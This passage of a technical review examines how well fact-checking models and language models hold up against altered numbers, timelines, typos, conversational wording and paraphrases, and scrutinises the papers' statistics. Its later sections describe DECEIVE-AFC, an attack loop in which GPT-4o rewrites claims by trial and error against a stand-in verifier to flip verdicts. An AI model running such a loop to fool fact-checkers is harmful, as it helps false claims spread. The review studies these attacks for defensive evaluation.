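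After training on all six kinds, the model was right 97.7% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no training for the task. Much of that gap comes from masked claims, on which GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17.0%. Without them, GPT-5.4 Pro would average about 87% and the trained model about 97%.

### Training on some alterations and testing on others

Numeration training seems to carry over well to three other kinds, and random replacement does almost as well. But every claim in the table is false, so a model can also score well by answering "false" too readily. Results on altered claims that remain true suggest that both models had mostly learned to reject changed numbers, even when the value was still right. The model trained on random replacements accepted only 18.4% of the true claims with a range, and the one trained on numeration accepted 34.2%.

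The same problem affects the results when the model was trained on five kinds and tested on the sixth. Without approximation in its training, it rejected 97.8% of the false claims containing "about" but accepted only 54.0% of the true ones. Aarnes and Setty call approximation redundant as a training category, but this holds only for false claims. Random replacement is the only kind they could leave out with little loss in performance. Masking and numeration had to be in the training data, and without direct training on negation the model scored only 67.3% on it, in a sample of 52 claims.

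Training on altered claims barely reduced accuracy on ordinary ones. Judging by the published figures, the model trained on unaltered claims labelled 96.5% of ordinary claims correctly, and the model trained on all six alterations labelled 96.1% correctly. Accuracy fell more on true claims with reworded numbers, from 95.8% to 91.4%.

Aarnes and Setty also tested whether the trained model compares quantities or merely recognises signs of tampering. They grouped the altered claims by how far the new value was from the old one. Training improved accuracy by 7.5 percentage points when the difference was at most 10%, and by 2.9 points when it was over 100%. They argue that a model that had learned to spot tampering would have improved most on the large, conspicuous changes. However, the untrained model already scored 96.7% on those, so it could gain at most 3.3 points. Training removed 88% of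 the errors on the large changes, compared with 62% on the small ones, so the result does not rule out that the model learned to spot tampering.

### Timelines built from a database

Few QuanTemp claims depend on the order of several events. To test fact-checkers on claims that do, Barik and colleagues built ChronoClaims from Wikidata, a database linked to Wikipedia that stores many facts with start and end dates. A program sorted the facts about a person into a timeline and picked three to five of them. A GPT model wrote each fact as a sentence, and the program joined the sentences with "and then", shuffling the order for false claims. GPT then reworded the result to make it sound natural.

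The set has 40,249 training claims and 3,735 test claims, about half of them without explicit dates. Two annotators checked 500 claims and agreed with about 97% of the labels. Most of the disagreements came from the rewording. For example, in one claim a man worked as a priest and then went to university, but GPT reversed the order when it reworded the claim. Barik and colleagues added an automatic check to remove such cases.

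Their system, ChronoFact, works in four steps:

1. It extracts events and dates from the claim and the evidence.
2. It matches each event in the claim with events in the evidence, according to their wording, their overall meaning and their dates.
3. It judges each event in the claim, and separately judges whether the events occurred in the stated order.
4. It combines these judgements into a verdict.

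During training, a penalty pushes the final verdict towards a logical rule:

P(supported) = smallest of the "supported" probabilities for the events and their order

P(refuted) = largest of the "refuted" probabilities for the events and their order

If the system gives each event in the Yona claim a 90% probability of being supported but gives their order only 10%, the rule gives the whole claim 10%. TACV, an older system by the same researchers, judges events one by one and accepted the claim.

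TACV also had trouble with events that happen twice. The footballer Georgi Andonov played for the Bulgarian club Botev Plovdiv from 2002 to 2006 and again in 2009. TACV checked a claim about his return against the dates of his first spell and labelled the claim refuted. ChronoFact matched the claim with the right spell.

The table gives macro-F1, which is F1 averaged over the possible verdicts. The last column covers T-QuanTemp, a set of 6,080 natural claims involving time, taken from QuanTemp.

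| System | Three events | Four events | Five events | Natural claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, without training | 70.1% | 57.7% | 55.5% | 53.1% |
| TACV | 67.5% | 63.0% | 61.8% | 49.7% |
| ChronoFact | 86.3% | 85.6% | 84.9% | 65.7% |

ChronoClaims has two verdicts, so random guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4o did not score much higher on claims with five events. GPT-4o is a 2024 model and was given no examples, whereas ChronoFact was trained on tens of thousands of claims made by the same program as the test claims. Shuffling may also produce careers that look implausible even without checking the evidence. Barik and colleagues report no test with the claims alone, so it is unclear how much a system could improve its score by using such clues.

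The check on order accounts for part of ChronoFact's lead. Without it, the system's overall score on ChronoClaims fell from 85.5% to 76.9%, which was still 13 points above TACV. On the natural claims, removing the check lowered the score by only 1.3 points. It may be that few of those claims depend on the order of events, or the check may work less well on them because their dates are less reliable.

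### Natural claims in the CheckThat! contest

CheckThat! is an annual fact-checking contest at the European conference CLEF. In the 2025 edition, teams judged numerical and temporal claims as true, false or conflicting (roughly half true). *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team called LIS came first in all three languages, with a macro-F1 of 59.5% in English, 50.3% in Spanish and 96.2% in Arabic. The Arabic claims had only two possible verdicts, which partly explains the high score. The lowest English score, 25.57%, equals the score a program would get by always answering "false".

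LIS used one language model to write questions about each claim, searched for evidence with those questions, and trained another model to give the verdict. Its English score was not significantly better than a baseline the organisers had published earlier.

*The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026) describes a different design for 2026. Each training claim comes with 20 reasoning traces, written arguments that each lead to a verdict. GPT-4o-mini produced them at different randomness settings, so their verdicts often differ. Teams train a ranker to put the most useful traces first and take the final verdict from the top of the list. This uses more computation per claim, in the hope that at least some traces will reach the correct verdict and that the ranker can recognise them.

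The final score averages macro-F1 and Recall@5, the share of a claim's useful traces that the ranker places in the top five. Even a perfect ranker can have a low Recall@5. If all 15 of a claim's traces lead to the correct verdict, for example, the top five can contain only a third of them.

*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (Sinha and Shrestha, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 59.0% and a Recall@5 of 24.8% in English, and 84.9% and 33.4% in Arabic. The English macro-F1 is close to the best 2025 result, but the organisers used new test claims, so the two are not strictly comparable. F1 varied widely between verdicts, from 88.8% for "false" and 72.4% for "true" to only 12.7% for "conflicting". Splitting claims into at most two parts lowered the macro-F1 to 55.8%.

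A reasoning trace counts as useful if it leads to the correct verdict, even if its arithmetic is wrong and the verdict is right by chance. Sinha and Shrestha say their best ranker takes the claim and the trace's verdict as input. If that is all it received, it could not compare the trace's argument with the evidence and only scored how well the verdict fit the claim, much like the claim-only models trained on FEVER.

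CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2*, the contest's official description, includes a sample that illustrates the difficulty. The claim, about a photograph supposedly taken from a hacked account, is labelled "conflicting". Six of its 15 traces end in that verdict and nine in "false", although nearly all contain the same point, that the evidence does not mention the photograph. The ranker placed all nine "false" traces above the other six and gave the wrong verdict.

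One claim counts as numerical because it mentions five people in a picture, but the number has little to do with the problem. Temporal claims make up 27% of the English collection, and in some of them the date matters just as little. V and colleagues give the example of a claim that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song. To check it, a system has to establish the influence rather than calculate with dates. A score on all the claims together is therefore a poor measure of temporal reasoning.

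### From altered numbers to real revisions

Altering claims by rule can isolate a weakness. If a model judges a claim correctly and then fails when only the number changes, the number must be involved in the failure. A wrong verdict on a natural claim is harder to trace because it could come from the search, the evidence, the reasoning or a disputed label. But natural claims show how much a weakness matters in claims people actually make, and a system cannot handle them by learning a short list of rules.

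The near-perfect scores of Aarnes and Setty's model come from conditions absent from CheckThat!. The same six rules produced its training and test claims, it was always given the right evidence, and it never had to recognise a half-true claim. To test the model beyond those rules, Aarnes and Setty used the real Wikipedia revisions in VitaminC, which include 5,227 pairs of old and new sentences in which a changed number reverses the verdict on a claim. People wrote these claims for the dataset, so they are not fully natural, but no program altered their numbers.

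| Training data | Both verdicts in a pair correct | Accuracy on QuanTemp, altered and unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| QuanTemp with all six alterations | 54.5% | 97.5% |
| VitaminC | 96.6% | 80.9% |
| Both | 97.2% | 98.2% |

Training on the alterations made the model much worse at judging real revisions. In a typical error, it accepted that a film had grossed more than $25 million when the evidence gave $24.9 million. Aarnes and Setty infer that it checks whether two numbers are roughly equal and ignores the words "more than". The doubtful labels may have encouraged this, because a model trained to reject "over 10–15 million" when the true figure is above 30 million learns to disregard "over".

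Part of the fall may have occurred because the trained model gives only a verdict, while the untrained one writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before it answers. VitaminC's evidence is also much shorter than QuanTemp's, at about 26 words, which may have contributed. An instruction that warned the trained model about this specific error raised its score on the pairs from 54.5% to 69.2%, recovering about half of what it had lost.

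The skill transferred better to another language than to another kind of claim. Training on English raised accuracy from 73.7% to 97.1% on Spanish claims that the same rules had made false. The 73.7% is uncertain because the untrained model gave a readable verdict on only 175 of the 717 claims.

Training on both datasets removed the weakness without lowering accuracy on either, but the added training data included examples of the comparisons the model had got wrong. Aarnes and Setty note that the six alterations do not cover date arithmetic or unit conversions, so a model trained on them could still fail on a claim about Armstrong's age.

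## Small changes of wording tested on language models

Changing a claim's wording can cause errors even when its facts and numbers stay the same. Mamta and Cocarascu tested this in *FACTEVAL* (2025) by altering FEVER's 9,999 test claims in 16 ways, such as misspelling a word or replacing an adjective. They gave the verifier the unchanged evidence directly, so the test involves no search.

They tested BERT, which they had trained on FEVER, and three small language models from 2023 and 2024: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The language models had no training for the task and were given either instructions alone (zero-shot) or instructions with six solved examples (few-shot). The table shows label accuracy for BERT and the zero-shot models.

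| Change to the claim | BERT | Llama | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.01% | 57.43% | 72.73% | 77.44% |
| Contractions ("did not" to "didn't") | 81.36% | 47.55% | 70.32% | 75.74% |
| Numbers written as words | 81.58% | 47.21% | 70.22% | 74.70% |
| Synonyms for adjectives | 81.35% | 46.82% | 69.72% | 74.26% |
| Typing errors | 75.03% | 44.22% | 66.98% | 72.10% |
| Words in random order | 73.15% | 35.71% | 60.33% | 65.04% |
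| Letters replaced by symbols, as in "M3xican" (50% setting) | 48.65% | 37.45% | 46.58% | 50.89% |

Replacing letters with symbols reduced accuracy the most, and reasoning did not prevent the drop. When told to think step by step, Mistral labelled 81.11% of the original claims correctly but only 42.70% of those with heavy symbol replacement.

### Attack success rate

Studies of this kind often report an attack success rate, the share of altered claims that make a verifier err. They usually count only claims the verifier judged correctly before the change. For zero-shot Mistral, Mamta and Cocarascu report rates of 3.76% for synonyms and 35.94% for heavy symbol replacement.

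Most of their rates match, at least closely, a calculation from the two accuracies:

Relative fall = (accuracy before − accuracy after) ÷ accuracy before

For Mistral and the symbols, the relative fall is (72.73 − 46.58) ÷ 72.73 = 35.96%. But in a relative fall, verdicts that the change corrects offset those it makes wrong. Suppose a verifier judges 80 of 100 claims correctly, and a change makes 10 of those verdicts wrong but corrects 4 others. The attack success rate is 10 ÷ 80 = 12.5%, while the relative fall is 6 ÷ 80 = 7.5%. If the published rates are relative falls, they understate how many verdicts the changes made wrong.

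Faulty claims can push the rates the other way. In one example, swapping characters turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979. Llama and Gemma changed their verdicts from "supported" to "refuted", which is correct for the new claim, but the paper presents both as failures. The synonym program, which uses WordNet as the 2019 organisers did, turned the film title *A Good Day to Die Hard* into "A nice Day to Die Hard". Randomly reordering words can also reverse who did what. Mamta and Cocarascu describe no manual check of the altered claims.

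### BERT's loss on almost unchanged claims

BERT's accuracy fell by 12.65 points when the program introduced contractions, 12.19 when it expanded them and 12.43 when it wrote numbers as words. Most FEVER claims should contain nothing for these changes to alter, and a change cannot lower accuracy by more than the share of claims it affects. The wording could explain the first two losses only if about an eighth of the claims had a phrase to contract, about another eighth had a contraction to expand, and BERT failed on nearly all of them.

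The other models' results make this explanation even less likely. Zero-shot Llama scored 47.55% on contractions and 49.75% on claims with look-alike characters, such as "ñ" for "n", at the 25% setting. Few-shot Gemma scored 49.54% on contractions and 57.69% when a quarter of the words had phonetic misspellings.

Some other difference between the original test set and the altered ones is a more likely cause. The published examples show side effects such as extra spaces around punctuation and lost capitals, but the spaces should hardly matter because BERT separates punctuation from words anyway. The researchers also had to add evidence for claims labelled "not enough information", and selecting different evidence for the altered sets could have lowered accuracy. The paper does not explain the loss, so this is a guess.

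If the mild changes share this hidden loss, the contraction set is a fairer baseline than the original claims. Against that baseline, BERT loses almost nothing with synonyms, about 6 points with typing errors and about 33 with heavy symbol replacement. These figures are approximate because Gemma's few-shot results suggest that not every altered set shares the loss.

### Training on altered claims

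Mamta and Cocarascu also retrained BERT with altered claims added to its training data. The table shows its attack success rate before and after.

| Change | How the program chooses it | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters to symbols, 25% setting | From a fixed list | 45.03% | 15.10% |
| Letters to symbols, 50% setting | From a fixed list | 48.24% | 17.08% |
| Phonetic misspelling, half the words | From a fixed list | 28.48% | 16.35% |
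| Look-alike characters, 50% setting | From a fixed list | 24.61% | 18.95% |
| One letter deleted | At random | 19.73% | 19.01% |
| Neighbouring letters swapped | At random | 23.47% | 23.56% |

Training helped with every change that draws on a fixed list but hardly helped with the random ones. BERT can learn that "3" often stands for "e", but random swaps produce new strings each time. Even after training, BERT's accuracy stayed below 79% on all the altered sets, while staying above 93% on ordinary claims. Retraining therefore seems to have repaired the damage from the symbols but not the hidden loss.

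Mamta and Cocarascu put six ordinary and six altered examples in Mistral's instructions. Compared with the earlier few-shot results, accuracy rose on 6 of the 20 altered sets and fell on 14. It rose from 51.72% to 64.18% for the lighter symbol replacement, but fell from 78.47% to 74.25% for inserted letters. The researchers attribute the losses to noise in the instructions.

The published rates understate the problem because they still use Mistral's old accuracy on ordinary claims, 83.82%, as the baseline. With the examples for contractions, that accuracy rose to 87.40%. The relative fall from this higher baseline is 7.7%, not the published 3.71%.

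### Claims with and without dates

Mamta and Cocarascu also compared 1,835 unaltered claims that mention a date or period with 8,150 that do not. They write that all models are more accurate on claims without dates, but their results for Gemma are mixed. The table shows accuracy with dates minus accuracy without, in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot | Step by step | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
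| Llama | −3.4 | −2.3 | −11.1 |
| Mistral | −0.7 | −3.8 | −5.7 |
| Gemma | +2.4 | −3.6 | +1.8 |

One of the paper's tables also seems to have Gemma's zero-shot and few-shot results swapped. The few-shot figures behind this comparison, weighted by the number of claims, average 77.44%, which is exactly the zero-shot accuracy in the main results. A swap would not change the finding that Gemma did slightly better on claims with dates in both settings.

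The margin of error is about 2.5 points, so chance could explain Gemma's advantage and Mistral's zero-shot loss, but not Llama's few-shot loss. Even so, checking a claim that mentions a date does not always require reasoning about time.

### Conversational claims and the page search

Outside a test like this one, a claim's wording also affects which pages a system finds. In *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) rewrote FEVER claims as people might say them in conversation. For example, a claim about a film's release became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006."

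Researchers trained a language model on conversations about Wikipedia topics and had it write several hundred versions of each claim. Filters removed versions that copied the original, dropped its names or changed its meaning, and only about 6% remained. Another filter then kept up to three versions of each claim that most resembled real conversation.

The table compares original and conversational claims. WikiAPI searches for Wikipedia pages that match words in the claim. The dense retriever converts claims and passages into lists of numbers and searches for passages whose lists are similar to the claim's. The researchers trained the systems separately on each kind of claim, so unfamiliarity with the style does not explain the losses.

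| Source of evidence | Recall of pages | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAPI | 90.0% → 72.2% | 73.8% → 60.9% | 69.5% → 52.4% |
| Dense retriever | 84.0% → 79.6% | 61.1% → 61.0% | 52.4% → 55.4% |
| Gold evidence supplied | – | 77.5% → 67.7% | – |

WikiAPI often searched for the wrong words. Filler such as "yes" returned the pages on the band Yes and its album of the same name. A remark that an actor "was with Fox" led systems to the page on foxes instead of the one on the broadcaster. None of the dense retriever's ten most frequent results came from filler words.

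The ten-point fall in accuracy with gold evidence is harder to interpret, because faulty labels could account for much of it. When people checked a sample, their verdicts matched the labels for 96% of original claims but only 82% of conversational ones. The researchers later chose the best version of each supported and refuted test claim by hand, so the test labels may be better than that. Faulty labels would not explain why WikiAPI found fewer of the right pages.

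Newer retrievers are less affected by changed wording. *When Claims Evolve* (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 retrievers on the related task of finding an existing fact-check for a claim that users have edited. It measured mean average precision, which is highest when the right fact-check comes first. On one set of tweets, rewriting claims in Jamaican Patois lowered the score of MiniLM, an older retriever, by 10.0 points and the score of NV-Embed, which is built on a language model, by 0.2.

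Having GPT-4o rewrite the claim in standard English before the search also helped. On claims with typing errors, this raised another older retriever's precision from 0.68 to 0.78, slightly above its score on clean claims. Changed names were harder to handle, and replacing every name in claims from a second set lowered even NV-Embed's score by 13 points. Some of those replacements may have changed what the claim was about, as when "seasonal flu" became "common cold".

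### Names that several people share

The Columbia team's tests with claims about people who share a name did not show whether the errors came from the retriever or the verifier. In *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP*, Chen, Gudipati and colleagues (2021) tested the two separately. They grouped people and things that share a name and wrote claims with enough information to tell them apart. For example, the claim "Abe Lincoln played the trombone" is about a jazz musician, not the president. In each group, they treated the person or thing with the most viewed page as the famous one.

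For claims about people, the best of four retrievers, BLINK, put the right page first for 64.4% of claims about the famous person and 49.0% of claims about the others. It got every claim in a group right for only 5.6% of the groups. Chen and colleagues then gave the pages to a BERT verifier trained on FEVER:

| Pages given to the verifier | Famous person | Less famous person |
|---|---|---|
| The right page | 73.6% | 80.3% |
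| BLINK's top 20 pages | 60.1% | 57.7% |

When given the right page, the verifier did better on the less famous people, so a shared name does not seem to be a problem once the search has succeeded. The retriever tends to return pages about famous people, which is why a claim about Patrick Stewart the merchant may bring up the actor.

Language models can also use context to tell apart people and places with the same name, but this only helps when the claim contains a clue about which one is meant. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) examined the numbers that Llama 2 7B uses to represent names. The numbers for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the input but clearly separate by the eighth layer.

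### Claims polished by a language model

Many people now use language models to polish their writing, which changes the wording of claims without intent to deceive. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects verdicts. A language model rewrote claims from scientific papers in five ways, such as correcting the grammar or making the tone more cautious. In two further tests, it inserted a single word, such as "approximately" or "noteworthy".

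Eleven open models then checked each claim against a table or figure that supports it and against an altered version that refutes it. Accuracy changed little. Of 154 comparisons with the original claims, only 10 showed a statistically significant change, and 2 of those were improvements. The largest significant drop was 7.3 points, in the share of claims one model judged correctly against both versions of the evidence.

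The models' confidence changed more consistently. Wu and colleagues ran each model ten times per claim and counted how often it answered "supported". A cautious tone raised this share in all 11 models, whether the evidence supported the claim or refuted it. For Gemma 4 31B, the share rose by 7.8 points when the evidence refuted the claim. For most claims, nearly all ten runs gave the same answer, so a shift of this size seldom changed the majority verdict.

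Some of the shift is reasonable, because "about 46.6%" is easier to support than "46.6%". But the shift remained after the researchers removed rewrites that put hedges before numbers or comparisons. Researchers who checked 282 rewrites judged that 81.8% kept the original meaning, though they often disagreed about which ones did not.

### Averaging confidence over paraphrases

If confidence depends on wording, one remedy is to average it over several wordings. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, did this for multiple-choice questions. Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of one and makes the set large enough to contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The simplest version of their score is:

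Score(answer) = average over paraphrases of [1 − P(answer, given the paraphrase)]

The method calculates this score for the correct answers to a separate set of questions and sets a threshold so that about 90% of those scores are at or below it. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose score meets the same condition.

The same calculation could apply to a fact-checker's three verdicts. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and three wordings of a claim give "supported" probabilities of 90%, 60% and 30%. Their scores are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, so the third wording would exclude "supported" if used by itself. Averaging the three scores gives 0.4, which is below the threshold and keeps "supported".

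The guarantee holds if the method treats the earlier questions and the new ones alike. If only the new questions have been reworded, paraphrasing a paraphrase must also give the same range of wordings as paraphrasing the original, which a paraphrasing program may not do exactly. Even when the guarantee holds, the 90% is an average over many questions and does not apply to each one individually.

On seven sets of questions, Xin and colleagues' method returned answer sets up to two to four times smaller than those based on the model's raw probabilities. Most of that reduction came from a small classifier trained on the model's internal states, while the paraphrases mainly made the results more stable. They did not test the method on fact-checking.

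### Larger and newer models

The closest test of larger models on fact-checking is *NumPert* (2025), which altered the numbers in true claims while keeping the claims true. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 3.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell by up to 38.8 points without reasoning, but by only 9.8 on the same kind of change with reasoning. However, in tests by Aarnes and Setty, GPT-5.4 Pro missed many changes that made a claim false.

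Typing errors, by contrast, reduced accuracy more when reasoning was turned on. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) added such errors to four general benchmarks, on which GPT-5.4 averaged 90.8% without them. Its accuracy fell by 9.3 points in standard mode and by 14.7 with reasoning. The paper suggests that the model misreads a word early and carries the mistake through its reasoning. Reasoning may help a model compare two values but do little when the model has misread the claim.

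Average error rates can also hide how easily someone could find a wording that causes an error. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to write paraphrases that cause errors and tried them on questions GPT-5 had first answered correctly. A single paraphrase caused an error 4.5% to 9.8% of the time, depending on the set of questions. With several paraphrases, at least one caused an error 12% to 25% of the time. These were factual questions rather than claims with evidence, but a person spreading a false claim can also try several wordings. Mamta and Cocarascu chose the words to alter at random, so their rates do not measure how often a persistent attacker could succeed.

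## Claims rewritten by language models, and whether they still say the same thing

Mamta and Cocarascu's program altered claims without using the verifier's responses to find better changes. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had language models rewrite claims by trial and error. They targeted fact-checkers that search the open web and reduced the accuracy of one from 78.7% to 53.7%, where guessing would give about 50%.

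This result depends on the rewritten claims keeping their original meaning. Cen and colleagues test for this with AtomEval, a method that counts only valid rewrites, but they applied it to similar rewrites of FEVER claims, not to those of Ou and colleagues.

### Rewriting by trial and error

The attacker in this study controls only the claim and sees only the verdict and the reasons given for it. Ou and colleagues, citing Liu and colleagues, consider this more realistic than attacking the evidence, because anyone can reword a claim but few people can plant pages that a web search will find.

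They use ten kinds of change, in three families. Four make a claim harder to search for, by using rare synonyms, describing people instead of naming them, adding irrelevant background or spreading the keywords over several clauses. Another four make it harder to reason about, by adding unrelated true statements, nesting clauses, or using speculative phrasing or double negatives. The last two turn a simple claim into a multi-hop one. In an example from Cen and colleagues, "Barack Obama signed the bill" becomes a claim about George W. Bush's immediate successor. HoVer's annotators made the same kind of replacement by hand.

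The attack runs in a loop:

1. GPT-4o rewrites the claim.
2. A stand-in fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o that searches the web, gives a verdict and its reasons.
3. GPT-4o compares these with the stand-in's response to the original claim.
4. Two smaller models check whether the meaning has changed.
5. A planning step stops the attack, refines the rewrite or switches to another kind of change.

The loop runs at most ten times per claim. More rounds raised the success rate, but each extra round helped less than the one before and added computation. Because the attacker tests its attempts on the stand-in, the failed ones never reach the real targets.

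### Transfer to other fact-checkers

The test claims come from MOCHEG, a collection of real-world claims. Ou and colleagues left out claims with the verdict "not enough information", leaving 817 positive and 825 negative ones.

They gave the finished rewrites to three other systems. HiSS splits a claim into parts and answers questions about each. LEMMA writes several search queries and adds the results to a language model's reasoning. DEFAME chooses its search tools and decides how far to search. For comparison, the researchers also tried four of the character-level changes that Mamta and Cocarascu had used, such as symbols in place of letters. The table shows accuracy:

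| System | Original claims | Most damaging character change | DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | 90.5% | – | 57.4% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% | 51.1% |

The table omits symbol replacement for HiSS, because HiSS refused to judge many of those claims.

DEFAME lost 25 points, about three quarters of the stand-in's loss. HiSS and LEMMA each lost about 15, but LEMMA had started only 16 points above chance, so it could not have dropped much further without falling below chance. HiSS was the only system that stayed clearly above chance. Checking a claim in parts may have helped it, but the systems differ in too many other ways to tell.

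The published attack success rates overstate DECEIVE-AFC's lead over character changes. For character changes, the rate is close to the fall in accuracy (8.5% for a fall of 8.4 points on HiSS). For DECEIVE-AFC, the rate is about a quarter higher than the fall on all three systems (19.5% for 15.6 points on HiSS), as if the researchers had divided by a smaller number of claims. Comparing accuracies is safer, and DECEIVE-AFC still lowers accuracy more on every system.

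These results may understate the effect of rewriting, because the test set keeps the original claim wherever no rewrite passed the check on meaning. Each accuracy is therefore an average over rewritten and original claims.

### Evidence from the open web

The stand-in scored 90.5% on the original claims partly by looking up the answers. Ou and colleagues acknowledge that it often found published fact-checks containing the claim and its verdict. When a rewrite changes the keywords, the search can miss such an article. The stand-in then has to weigh other evidence, which it may never have done for the original. Some of its drop on rewritten claims could therefore come from missing the published answer rather than from misjudging evidence. The same may apply to the other three systems, since they also search the open web.

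The stand-in's accuracy also fell unevenly. Its published precision and recall imply a drop from 85% to 40% on positive claims and from 96% to 75% on negative ones. If "positive" means true, as it presumably does, the rewrites mostly caused it to reject true claims. The share of false claims it accepted also rose, from about 4% to 25%. That increase matters more for the spread of misinformation, but the overall accuracy figure doesn't show it.

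Researchers using FEVER's frozen copy of Wikipedia can check whether a system found the gold evidence. The open web has no list of gold evidence, and its pages and search rankings change, so it is hard to tell a failed search from faulty reasoning. Ou and colleagues instead compared the reasons the fact-checker gave before and after each rewrite. The two sets of reasons shared fewer words when the attack succeeded (an overlap score of 0.47) than when it failed (0.62). They conclude that the attack works by changing how the system uses evidence. But a system that changes its verdict has to give different reasons, whatever caused the change. It would also give different reasons if the rewrite had changed the claim's meaning.

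### Two checks on meaning

During the loop, a rewrite has to pass two automatic tests. One model rates how similar it is to the original, and the score must be at least 0.85. Another model checks for entailment in both directions, meaning that the rewrite must follow from the original and the original from the rewrite.

To measure the guard's effect, Ou and colleagues removed it from the loop but kept the final check:

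| Version | Verdict changed | Verdict changed and final check passed |
|---|---|---|
| With the guard | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| Without the guard | 43.3% | 23.1% |

Without the guard, nearly half of the changed verdicts came from rewrites that failed the final check, compared with about one in eight with it. A language model asked to mislead a fact-checker often changes what the claim says, and the guard makes this less common.

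The final check is looser than the guard. It requires only a similarity of 0.70 and no contradiction between the two claims. People reviewed the rewrites that passed this check but not the guard, but the researchers don't report how many there were or how many the reviewers rejected.

The loosening matters because a claim can lose content without contradicting the original. In an example from Cen and colleagues, the claim that a CEO resigned in 2020 because of a scandal is rewritten to say that the CEO stepped down "under debated circumstances during the early 2020s". If the CEO left in 2021 after a dispute over strategy, the original is false but the rewrite is true. A fact-checker would be right to accept the rewrite, but the attack would count as a success unless a reviewer noticed that the meaning had changed.

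Ou and colleagues had reason to loosen the rule. A model that compares two sentences may reject a sound rewrite because it lacks a background fact, such as that Obama succeeded Bush. A strict rule would also exclude some of their own types of rewrite, because a claim with an extra fact never follows from the original.

### How AtomEval compares two claims

AtomEval splits the original claim and its rewrite into small statements called atoms, each with up to four components: subject, relation, object and modifier. "Lincoln died in 1900" has the subject "Lincoln", the relation "died", no object and the modifier "in 1900". AtomEval compares the parts of the two claims with each other, whereas systems that decompose claims check each part against evidence.

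In the first version of AtomEval, a model trained on 2,000 claims does the splitting. It did better than GPT-4, which reached an F1 of 0.67 on 500 test claims. A rewrite then gets this score:

Validity = gate × max(0, 1 − penalty)

Penalty = 0.3 × core distortion + 0.3 × contradiction + 0.3 × topic drift + 0.1 × copied evidence

The gate is 0 if any atom in the rewrite matches the original in exactly three of the four components, and 1 otherwise. "Lincoln died in 1865" therefore scores 0, because only the modifier has changed. Core distortion measures how much essential content the rewrite has lost or altered, contradiction measures conflicts within the rewrite, and topic drift measures unrelated additions. Copied evidence has a low weight because repeating the evidence does not by itself change the claim.

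Under the rule of exactly three, the gate lets "Lincoln was shot in 1865" through because it differs from the original in two components, even though this makes it less faithful than the rewrites the gate blocks. Only the penalties can then lower its score, and Cen and colleagues set the penalty weights by hand. If each penalty runs from 0 to 1, a rewrite that has lost all its essential content but has no other fault still scores 0.7.

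To test the method, annotators examined 420 rewrites of 100 claims. They judged 217 invalid, which gives a correct rate of 48%, far below the 89.5% of the hand-written rules of 2019. The next table shows how well AtomEval detected each fault:

| Fault | Estimated number | Reported faults that were real | Real faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One component changed | 46 | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| Core distortion | 72 | 76.9% | 83.3% |
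| Topic drift | 58 | 68.9% | 87.5% |
| Contradiction | 27 | 66.9% | 61.1% |

It missed about four in ten contradictions. Some contradictions are blatant, such as a claim that Prescott, Arizona, is both inside and outside the United States, but Cen and colleagues note that implicit ones require more interpretation. The four counts add up to 203, so if the estimates are right, at least 14 of the 217 invalid rewrites had none of these faults.

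### Success rates after removing invalid rewrites

Cen and colleagues first applied AtomEval to rewrites of 400 refuted FEVER claims. Three language models produced the rewrites using five methods taken from earlier attacks, including one modelled on the GPT-2 claims of 2019. The verifier, Llama 3 8B trained on FEVER, was given the evidence and did not have to search for it.

In the most successful attack, Mistral 7B changed the style of the claims. Its success rate fell from 55.79% to 33.50% after AtomEval removed invalid rewrites. But the two rates seem to have different denominators. The first equals 212 out of 380, where 380 is probably the number of claims the verifier had judged correctly before the attack, and the second equals 134 out of 400. With 380 as the denominator for both, the second rate is 35.3%. Either way, more than a third of the apparent successes were invalid.

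GPT-4's rewrites succeeded 2.6% to 8.2% of the time, depending on the method, compared with 13.5% to 55.8% for Mistral and Qwen2.5 32B. But GPT-4's successful rewrites were more often valid, with 103 of 125 passing the check, as calculated from the percentages. The smaller models may have succeeded more often partly because they were less careful about following the instruction to preserve the claim.

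A later version of AtomEval supports that explanation. Cen and colleagues replaced the gate and the weighted score with a yes-or-no rule: every atom of the original must follow from the rewrite. The program also checks that dates, quantities and words such as "only" have survived. They used GPT-4.1 and Mistral 7B to write the claims, and BERT and Gemma 7B, both trained on FEVER, to judge them. These are the totals for all five attack methods:

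| Rewriter | Verifier | Apparent successes | Valid successes | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | BERT | 454 | 291 | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | BERT | 871 | 171 | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemma 7B | 321 | 87 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B | 998 | 93 | 9% |

Mistral had two to three times as many apparent successes as GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 had many more valid successes against BERT and about as many against Gemma. Ranking the attackers by raw success rate would have wrongly put Mistral first.

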